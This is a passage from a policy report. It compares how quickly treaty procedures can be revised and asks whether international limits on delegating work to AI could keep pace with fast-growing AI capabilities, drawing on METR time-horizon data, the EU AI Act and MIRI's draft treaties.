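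The revision would have given the European Union much of what it had asked for. It would have let parties stop protecting fossil fuels, and the EU planned to end protection for most new fossil fuel investments in August 2023 and for existing ones ten years after the revision took effect. Several EU members still announced in the autumn of 2022 that they would leave, and the EU could not agree to support the text, so the parties postponed the vote. France, Germany and Poland had left by the end of 2023. The United Kingdom left in April 2025 and the EU in June 2025. The other parties adopted the modernised text in December 2024, after the EU had given notice.

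The treaty has a 20-year sunset clause, so a government that left could face claims over existing investments for longer than under the revised text. Supporters of modernisation cited this as a reason to stay. But the revision would bind only parties that ratified it, and would not formally enter into force until three quarters of all parties had done so. A government that left would at least know when its exposure to those claims would end.

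### Timing and bargaining power

Speed accounts for part of the difference. UPU members reached a deal 11 months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, while the Energy Charter parties took more than four years from the start of their talks to adopt a text. Italy had left before those talks began. The American notice also gave UPU members a deadline, whereas delay did very little harm to the satisfied parties for most of the energy negotiations.

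But a faster procedure might not have kept the Europeans in the Energy Charter Treaty. They had the revised text in 2022, and their own side held up its adoption. The postal dispute was about a price, which negotiators could raise in stages, but many critics of the energy treaty objected to protecting fossil fuel investors at all and did not want to concede a few more years of protection.

The United States and the EU members also had different kinds of bargaining power. The United States was a single country with a huge market, and its departure risked seriously disrupting other postal services. It also wanted to stay, because leaving would have meant arranging its own mail agreements with many countries. The EU and its members made up about half of the Energy Charter's parties and could rely on EU law to govern investment among themselves. They needed the treaty less, so the other parties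 had little to offer them. This is close to the hypothetical case in which a state's outside option has become so good that no new division of benefits would keep it in.

### Do concessions invite more threats?

If a state gets better terms by giving notice of withdrawal, others may try the same thing. None of these studies tests this directly, and exit records would rarely show it, because a state whose threat succeeds usually stays. In Daßler and colleagues' model, stronger members hold back from exploiting weaker ones because they know the weaker ones could leave, so an exit clause can also work without anyone using it or even threatening to.

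Investment treaties offer a hint that one successful renegotiation may encourage another. In Haftel and Thompson's data, governments that had renegotiated before were more likely to do so again, and 15 countries accounted for more than half of the renegotiations. Romania alone had almost 40, but it had to bring its treaties into line with EU law when it joined the Union, so its record does not show that one concession led to the next.

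The postal deal limited the incentive to copy the United States in two ways. Other countries could use the new rates under general rules, so they did not have to make threats of their own. The United States also paid $40 million for the change. The payment resembles the penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model of escape clauses, though it was modest for a country of that size.

The United States is still willing to leave international agreements. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all US memberships of international organisations, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, cited by United Nations University (2026), he then ordered withdrawal from a list of organisations and treaties that he considered contrary to American interests. The postal deal is probably not the cause, because the United States had already left or announced that it would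 leave several agreements before 2019, and Trump did not ask for new terms in the memorandum.

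## Could treaty procedures keep up with AI?

The members of the Universal Postal Union took 11 months to settle a dispute over the price of delivering packages, which is quick by treaty standards. Parties to an AI agreement would have to revise rules about a technology that changes much faster than the post. These rules, called *AI delegation limits*, set what decisions or tasks people may hand to AI systems and how much human control must remain. For example, a limit might specify how much work an AI system may do before a person has to check it. Most existing procedures would be too slow to keep such a limit current, and the fastest are fast mainly because the parties have very little left to decide.

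### Where the time goes

A rule change goes through five stages. Someone notices that the rule no longer fits, a party proposes a new one, the parties decide, the change enters into force, and governments apply it at home. The table shows how long each stage took in earlier cases, or the minimum where a treaty sets one:

| Procedure | Noticing | Proposing | Deciding | Entry into force | Applying at home |
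|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline liability limits | Review every 5 years | No proposal needed | 3 months to object | 3 more months | Varies by country |
| Chemical weapons lists, 2018–2020 | 7 months after the Salisbury attack | 3 months in the executive council | 10 months, because Russia objected | 6 months | Varies by country |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment, 1995 | Expert assessment at least every 4 years | 6 months' notice | One annual meeting | 8 months | US regulators must follow; other countries may need a new law |
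| MARPOL annexes | Left to governments | 6 months' notice | One committee session | At least 16 months | Ports also check foreign ships |
| CFE Flank Document | Russia complained from early 1993 | About 3 years of talks | Part of the talks | Almost 12 months | Some parts applied from adoption |
| Kigali Amendment | HFC use was already growing | 7 years of negotiations | Part of the negotiations | 26 months | 22 parties still outside after 10 years |

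In the Montreal and MARPOL procedures, the vote or consensus decision takes a few days. The delay comes from the notice period before the meeting and the waiting period after it. Governments need time to study a proposal and companies need time to prepare for it, so removing these periods would probably lead to worse decisions and poorer compliance.

Waiting for meetings also adds delay. Parties to the Montreal Protocol must circulate proposed adjustments at least six months before the annual meeting. A party that just misses this deadline has to wait for the following year's meeting, so its change takes about 26 months instead of 14.

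### How fast AI capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes in half its attempts. It comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

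Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

At that pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. In 14 months, they double 3.9 times, growing to about 15 times their original length. The last column of the table uses a slower doubling time of seven months, close to the average from 2019 to 2025. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year in that period, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

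| Delay | Example | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | An emergency procedure | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | Airline liability limits, once notified | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | Chemical weapons lists, with no objection | 10 times | 3 times |
| 14 months | Montreal Protocol adjustment | 15 times | 4 times |
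| 22 months | MARPOL annex | 70 times | 9 times |
| 26 months | Montreal adjustment that just misses a meeting | 150 times | 13 times |

Suppose parties propose a limit suited to models with a horizon of 27 hours, or between three and four working days. Under the Montreal procedure, the limit would take effect when models could do tasks of about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If the parties had just missed a meeting, models could do tasks of about 4,000 hours, or two working years, by the time the limit took effect. Under a 30-day procedure, which one draft AI treaty discussed in the next section would allow for some changes, the horizon would have grown to only about 33 hours.

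Noticing could be much faster for AI than for chemicals, since METR can measure a model in as little as one to two weeks. But METR does not measure every model, and it can publish results long after a model's release.

### Capability is not delegation

The growth rate seems fairly solid for the kind of tasks METR uses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the doubling time were 10 percent longer or shorter than 3.6 months, horizons would grow 12-fold or 20-fold, respectively, during a Montreal adjustment. The trend could still slow down or speed up, and extrapolating to tasks that take humans two working years goes far beyond anything METR has measured.

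A 15-fold longer horizon also does not mean a model is 15 times as capable. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept the exponential trend but show that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains in capability. They estimated how hard 228 of METR's tasks were for 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a model could make the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also note that the human times for 29 percent of the tasks are expert estimates, because METR had no valid measurement.

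Models do worse on work that is messier than these tests. The same METR update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, though the newest models had improved in a year from clearly below the required standard to borderline above it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

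Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how much people delegate, because a government can give a weak system a great deal of authority or supervise a strong one closely. Before it lets a system act alone, a government should also care about success rates much higher than 50 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

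Some delegation limits do not depend on capability, such as a rule that only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons, which contains no number that could go out of date. The calculation matters for limits based on evidence about what AI systems can do, such as how long a system may work unsupervised or which models need outside testing. After a year's delay, governments would be applying these limits using conclusions about models that developers have since replaced, even if real work is changing more slowly than the benchmarks.

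### What the European Union can change quickly

The nearest existing law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It binds 27 countries, though it is not a treaty between independent rivals. To keep up with technical change, it lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, update some parts by *delegated act*, a rule the Commission adopts under powers the legislature has given it.

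One of these parts is a threshold for general-purpose AI models. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. The European Commission's page on Article 51 still gives this original figure. Meeting the threshold brings extra duties, unless the developer can show that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Developers must notify the EU within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

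A fixed amount of computation is a poor measure of capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years, and would no longer exceed the threshold. The drafters expected this, and under Article 51(3), reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

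Under Article 97, once the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This is tacit acceptance with a much shorter wait than in shipping, though time horizons would still grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. The whole process takes longer, because the Commission must first consult national experts and draft the text.

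The Commission has similar power over the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, scoring credit and running critical infrastructure. The rules for these uses come closest to delegation limits, because they require humans to be able to oversee the system. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use by delegated act only if the use falls within a listed area and is at least as risky as those already listed. New areas, bans and starting dates need legislation.

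### How the EU postponed its own rules

The EU's first amendment of the Act through new legislation took just over eight months. The Commission proposed the package of changes on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That is very fast for a law that both the Parliament and the Council must approve. The original Act took more than three years. Even so, AI time horizons would have grown almost fivefold over those eight months at METR's rate.

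The EU moved quickly because most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It published the amendments only nine days before that date. As with the CFE's Flank Document, governments faced a deadline after which doing nothing would leave them worse off.

The quick changes mainly postponed existing rules. The rules for Annex III uses were delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the delay was meant to ensure that technical standards, guidelines and national authorities were in place before enforcement began. These were plainly running late. The Commission did not publish its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk until 19 May 2026, and then only as a draft, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.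 Without the delay, companies would have had 75 days to use them before the Annex III rules applied.

The same package tightened the Act by banning AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The legislature could move quickly on a ban that was easy to state and that few people opposed, much as governments did with the shipping emission rules for the North-East Atlantic.

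For the high-risk rules, the longest delay came in the last of the five stages. By December 2027 more than three years will have passed since the Act entered into force, and a faster way to amend the list would not have shortened that delay. A treaty on AI would have a worse version of this problem, because most treaty bodies have a smaller staff than the Commission and no court that can make a member state comply.

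### Limits tied to measured capability

Parties can reduce the number of decisions they have to make by putting a test in the treaty instead of a figure. A limit could apply to any model whose measured time horizon exceeds a certain length, or whose error rate on a given task is above 1 percent. Testing a new model would then determine whether the limit applied to it, and no government would have to propose a change. The airline liability limits work this way, with inflation as the measure.

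Inflation is much easier to agree on than an AI model's time horizon. When Cotra wrote in March 2026, METR's estimate for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models take about 13 months to get from the lower figure to the upper one. The uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a limit could therefore span almost as much time as an entire Montreal adjustment takes. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help with measuring today's models. But it has had to extend its tests twice in 2026, and each time the parties to a treaty would have had to decide whether the new test still measured what they had agreed on.

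People can also disagree about whether a threshold has been met, as a dispute over one company's own rules shows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when AI capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained earlier pace and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the published evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic.

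Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Governments that see each other as military rivals would have stronger reasons to hide such evidence and would be less willing to accept a conclusion without it.

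The parties would also have to agree on whether to loosen or tighten the delegation limit as AI systems become more capable. Everyone expects a liability cap to rise with prices, but a more capable AI system may warrant more freedom because it makes fewer mistakes, or less because it could do more damage. The parties cannot settle this with a single capability score, so they would probably have to base the limit on separate tests of reliability and dangerous abilities.

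### Schedules that tighten automatically

If the parties agree in advance on a schedule of steps and dates, they don't need to measure AI. In 1995, the parties to the Montreal Protocol set out 15 years of limits on the pesticide methyl bromide in one decision. Developed countries had to keep their use at the 1991 level at first, cut it to 25 percent below that level starting in 2001 and 50 percent below starting in 2005, and end it in 2010, except for critical uses.

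The main advantage of a schedule is political. Under most procedures, a state that likes the existing terms can keep them by stalling, as B did in the earlier worked example. Under a schedule, stalling lets the next step take effect, so the states that want to relax the rule have to persuade the others. This protection depends on how hard the voting rule makes it to change the schedule. The EU's high-risk rules also had starting dates fixed in advance, and the legislature moved them by majority decisions.

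A schedule for AI would have to depend on a forecast, and even short-term forecasts are difficult. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though the figures are not strictly comparable because METR had changed the tasks. A negotiator who had revised a schedule in March to match Cotra's new view might have made it less accurate.

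The methyl bromide schedule could work despite bad forecasts because its end point was zero. The parties could speed it up if substitutes arrived early or grant exemptions if they arrived late, and they later brought the final date forward to 2005. AI delegation has no obvious end point, except for the few uses that governments want to ban outright. A schedule seems better suited to duties with a clear direction, such as requiring developers to report more incidents or admit more inspectors each year.

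### Temporary emergency changes

Capability tests and schedules both require the parties to foresee what kind of problem will arise. For problems they don't foresee, a treaty can let a small body immediately impose a limit that lapses unless all the parties later confirm it. Similarly, the 1961 UN convention on narcotic drugs lets the UN's drugs commission require the parties to provisionally apply the main controls to a new substance while the commission decides whether to control it.

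An emergency limit has to last until the ordinary procedure can replace it. Suppose a body takes 30 days to impose a limit that expires after six months. If the parties began a Montreal-style adjustment on the day the body started this process, the adjustment would take effect only in the fourteenth month, leaving seven months with no limit. To close the gap, the emergency limit would have to last 13 months, during which time horizons would grow about 12-fold. Governments willing to hand over power for a few weeks might not accept 13 months, and the limit could be out of date before they confirmed it. It would be better to shorten the ordinary procedure as well, for instance by letting the parties meet online within two months.

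If confirmation requires consensus, one state can end the limit by withholding its agreement, but if a qualified majority is enough, the most powerful states may refuse to join. States would accept a narrow power more easily. For example, the emergency body could be allowed to pause a new kind of delegation but not to permit one. If a pause proved to be a mistake, it could be reversed, and the parties would have lost some months of benefits.

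Emergency powers would work well with capability tests. A test result could start a temporary limit automatically, so governments would not have to argue about whether there was an emergency. Because the limit would expire by itself, a disputed or mistaken result would do less harm. The parties would still have to agree in advance on who runs the test and what access the testers get.

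## How could limits on delegation to AI be adjusted?

No international agreement yet appears to contain a limit on delegation to AI that would need regular adjustment, such as a cap on how long an AI system may work before a person checks the results. Two draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, contain the most detailed procedures that could be used to adjust such a limit, although the treaties themselves limit how developers train AI rather than what people delegate to it.

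### Why limit delegation?

One reason to limit delegation to AI is that AI systems make mistakes, and a person who checks the work can catch some of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason, which would apply even if AI systems worked perfectly and never turned against people. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need citizens who earn wages and pay taxes. If AI systems do most of the work, companies and governments will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.

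Each step in delegating work to AI may look sensible, because the AI system is cheaper or faster than the person it replaces. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't. The winners can then use their money to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more automation.

This is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But if the forecast is right, a company or country that held back alone would fall behind without solving the problem. The case for a treaty is that it could hold competitors to the same limit.

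### What governments have agreed so far

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and included no inspections or procedure for changes, though a rule about a single decision has little need for such a procedure.

President Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, at least by the American account. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no major military operation should start without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military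 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

The United States and China had already agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November.

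Wider talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have gone badly. The convention restricts arms such as blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

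*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so the majority kept making concessions to Russia and the United States. By Friday night, the "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, but Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m.

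The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that governments wanting one will have to pursue it elsewhere.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it, but China did not take part in the negotiations. The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used. It leaves out national defence, and each party decides whether to ban particular uses. Under Article 28, the organisation's Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment,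 which then enters into force 30 days after every party has accepted it. Because any party can block an amendment, the convention would be a poor place for a limit that needs frequent changes.

### Two drafts that limit AI training

MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues revised the draft in a November 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

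Both versions ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need clearance from the treaty's technical staff or inspectors. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead.

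The two versions share an emergency procedure but give the final say to different governments:

| | Draft published with the book | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Emergency change to a threshold | The director-general acts alone, for 30 days | The same |
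| Approval needed to keep it | A majority of the council members voting | Every council member |
| Change to the main text | Every party accepts it, or none rejects it within 90 days if the council has recommended it | Every council member agrees; other parties have no vote |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and the loss of all large chip clusters | The same |

In the book's draft, the council has 24 hours to look for consensus on an emergency change and then votes. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could confirm a threshold that binds every party. No member has a veto, so the United States and China could both be outvoted. Amending the main text is much harder, because a third of the parties must agree to consider a proposal and a single rejection defeats it.

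In Scher and colleagues' paper, two governments can rewrite the main text for everybody, but either can stop an emergency change from lasting more than 30 days. They explain that an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to approve. They also think that requiring consensus on the council protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them.

Requiring consensus makes the thresholds as hard to tighten as to loosen. Like the EU's threshold, they would become looser over time if nobody changed them, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this computation falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, to keep the same capability out of reach, the council would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 10^23 in two years and to 10^22 in a little over four. Both drafts restrict research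 on better algorithms, partly to slow this loosening.

One adjustment can also make another necessary. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that owners may keep unmonitored, takes about a week to perform 10^22 operations and almost two years to perform 10^24. If the council lowered the ban's threshold to 10^23, the same cluster could reach it in about ten weeks. The council would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters too, and inspectors would then have to find many more sites.

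Under the emergency procedure, the director-general may act "where inaction poses a security risk", which could justify loosening a threshold as well as tightening it, for example to train a model that defends against cyberattacks. Neither draft specifies whether the director-general may renew a change when it lapses. In the paper, each council member also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a member could use it during the 30 days.

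### What leaving would cost

Both drafts attach far heavier consequences to withdrawal than any treaty described so far. During the notice year, the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After it leaves, if the remaining parties have credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence, they may still act against it with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force.

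In the earlier worked example, this would make leaving far worse for A than staying. A would stay, but it would lose the threat to leave, the kind of threat that won the United States better terms on airline liability and postal rates. Under the paper's rules, a dissatisfied state outside the council would have no vote on amendments and no realistic way out. Many governments would probably refuse to join for that reason.

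The exit terms would hardly restrain the United States or China, since nobody could force either to give up its chips without risking a major war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that deterring withdrawal is difficult in practice, citing North Korea as an example. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

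MIRI's *Summary* also accepts that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like this. It suggests starting with a joint American and Chinese pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, followed by secure channels between officials, then advance notice of large training runs, and later binding limits. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

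### An illustration: one country asks to double a cap

A delegation limit could use a similar procedure but treat tightening and loosening differently. Suppose that 20 countries, including the two leading AI powers, agree on a cap for AI systems that run power grids and payment networks. A system may do work that would take a skilled person up to eight hours, and then a person must review it before it continues. The parties make the cap easy to lower and hard to raise:

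| | Lowering the cap | Raising the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start | The head of the treaty's technical body | Any party |
| Evidence | Signs of a serious risk | Tests that show fewer mistakes |
| Votes | 11 of 20 within 60 days, or the old cap returns | 15 of 20, including both AI powers, within five months of the request |
| Timing | Immediate | Two steps, six months apart |

Country C cannot find enough reviewers, so it asks to double the cap to 16 hours. The technical body first has to work out the effect. Suppose the systems make one serious mistake per 1,000 hours of work and reviewers catch every mistake at the next review. In 8,000 hours of work there will be eight mistakes, whatever the cap. With reviews every eight hours, a mistake goes unnoticed for an average of four hours, or 32 hours for all eight. With reviews every 16 hours, the total rises to 64. The systems would have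 to make half as many mistakes, one per 2,000 hours, to bring the total back to 32.

C therefore has to show that its systems meet this standard. If they complete 6,000 hours of test work without a serious mistake, the technical body can be 95 percent confident that they meet it. Those hours are about three years' work for one person. AI systems would finish much sooner, but people would have to design the tasks and check the results. A system that only just met the standard would have a 5 percent chance of passing this test, while one ten times better would have a 74 percent chance. To be likely to pass, C needs systems much more reliable than the rule requires.

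C's systems pass after four months. A month later the parties vote 16 to 4 in favour, with both AI powers in the majority. The cap rises immediately to 12 hours and is due to reach 16 hours six months later, 11 months after C's request. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, models' time horizons would have grown about eightfold by then, so C might already want to request a higher cap.

In the eighth month, an AI system at a bank in another country sends payments to the wrong accounts for most of a 12-hour task before a reviewer notices. That same day, the head of the technical body lowers the cap for payments to eight hours. Twelve parties vote to confirm this, one more than necessary. The cap for power grids still rises to 16 hours on schedule, so C gets the part of its request that it needed for its grid.

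The fixed date for the vote matters as much as the majorities because it prevents the other parties from stalling, as the CFE parties did when they left an agreement unratified for years. C may still not get what it wants, but an AI power that opposes C's request has to vote against it openly.

However, this design can make the lower cap for payments harder to adopt. Once the parties confirm it, any six of them can keep it in place, because raising the cap takes 15 votes. A government that is unsure about the evidence may therefore vote against confirming the lower cap, even if it would gladly accept it for a year. The parties could instead confirm a lower cap for one year at a time, with 11 votes needed for each renewal. The lower cap might then lapse through neglect, but that risk is probably worth taking to win the votes of unsure governments.

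### Keeping in step could mean loosening

A procedure for updating limits as AI advances may lead the parties to relax them whenever rivals delegate more. If the parties double an eight-hour cap four times, AI systems can do 128 hours of work between reviews, which is more than three working weeks. Each doubling might look safe because the previous one went well.

A treaty reduces this pressure among its parties, since a rival bound by the same cap cannot gain an advantage by ignoring it. In the illustration, C also has to show that its systems have become more reliable, and pointing out that other countries delegate more does not help its case. The parties can put their most important prohibitions, such as the one on AI launching nuclear weapons, in the main text, which the adjustment procedure cannot change.

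Testing AI systems for reliability is a good answer to worries about mistakes, but it does not address the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. In their scenario, people lose influence because AI systems do the work well, so the systems would pass a reliability test at every step. To prevent this outcome, the parties would need to test something else, such as whether a country still has enough trained people to take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how far people have lost influence, but there is no accepted measure that a treaty could use.

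### Delegation is harder to count than computation

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. Delegation is harder to detect because it happens wherever somebody accepts an AI system's answer without checking it. An inspector can measure a data centre's power use but cannot tell from this whether a manager read a report before approving it. A company could also comply with a limit on paper by paying people to approve AI systems' answers without checking them.

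Scher and colleagues chose to limit training partly for this reason. They warn that controlling how people use finished models would require more invasive measures. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed ban's threshold, and anyone can download many of them.

The parties could concentrate on a few fields where regulators already inspect operators, such as power grids, payment networks and nuclear plants. Operators could record each AI task and each review, and inspectors could check a sample. Inspectors could also plant errors to see whether the reviewers notice. This seems feasible for a few hundred large operators, but not for the millions of ordinary offices where much of the gradual shift that Kulveit and colleagues describe would happen.

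### Great powers want vetoes

Great powers tend to want vetoes, and the talks on autonomous weapons show how the United States and Russia use them. The book's draft does not account for this preference. It is hard to imagine the United States or China letting six other governments set limits on its most valuable technology. The paper is more realistic, but its emergency changes last only as long as both powers want them to.

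A veto does less harm when it applies only to loosening a limit, because deadlock then leaves the stricter rule in place. The two AI powers in the illustration have this kind of veto, but either can still be outvoted on a lower cap. If they refused to join on those terms, the parties could let them veto any lower cap that lasts more than 60 days. A great power would then risk a couple of months of inconvenience, and the other parties could still respond quickly to an accident.

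The director-general may be reluctant to use even a temporary power. In both drafts, the council appoints the director-general for four years and can renew the appointment once. In the paper, these decisions require the agreement of both the United States and China, so a director-general who hopes for a second term has good reason not to upset either.

### Countries outside the treaty

A stricter limit gives companies more reason to move to countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

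Their drafts deal with this by barring parties from selling AI chips to non-parties without permission, which the technical body would normally refuse. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans and could limit training while a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips. It would do less to limit delegation, because a country that already has chips and downloadable models can delegate as many decisions to AI as it likes.

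For commercial services, parties could copy the shipping rule that foreign vessels must meet local standards in port. A payment company from a non-party would have to comply with the limits on delegation to do business in a party's market. Armed forces do not need access to foreign markets, so military limits would depend on whether the main rivals had joined.

### Consent to fast changes

In the book's draft, one official can change a rule for every party overnight. In the paper, two governments can amend the whole agreement for the others, whose parliaments may have ratified a rather different text. Under the Montreal Protocol, all parties take part in deciding on adjustments.

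Defenders can answer that governments would consent to the procedure when they joined, much as the US Senate did with the Montreal Protocol. This is convincing only if the power is narrow enough for a parliament to foresee how officials might use it. A power to lower one cap, within a stated range and for 60 days, would probably qualify. But the paper's council can change almost anything, and it does not have to adopt amendments that the other parties recommend.

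Scher and colleagues leave room to add members to the council, and other parties can take part in its discussions by invitation. Giving those parties a vote on permanent changes would slow the council down but need not delay the response to emergencies, since the director-general could still act at once. The 30-day limit would be too short, because dozens of governments would have to study the evidence and consult their parliaments before voting.
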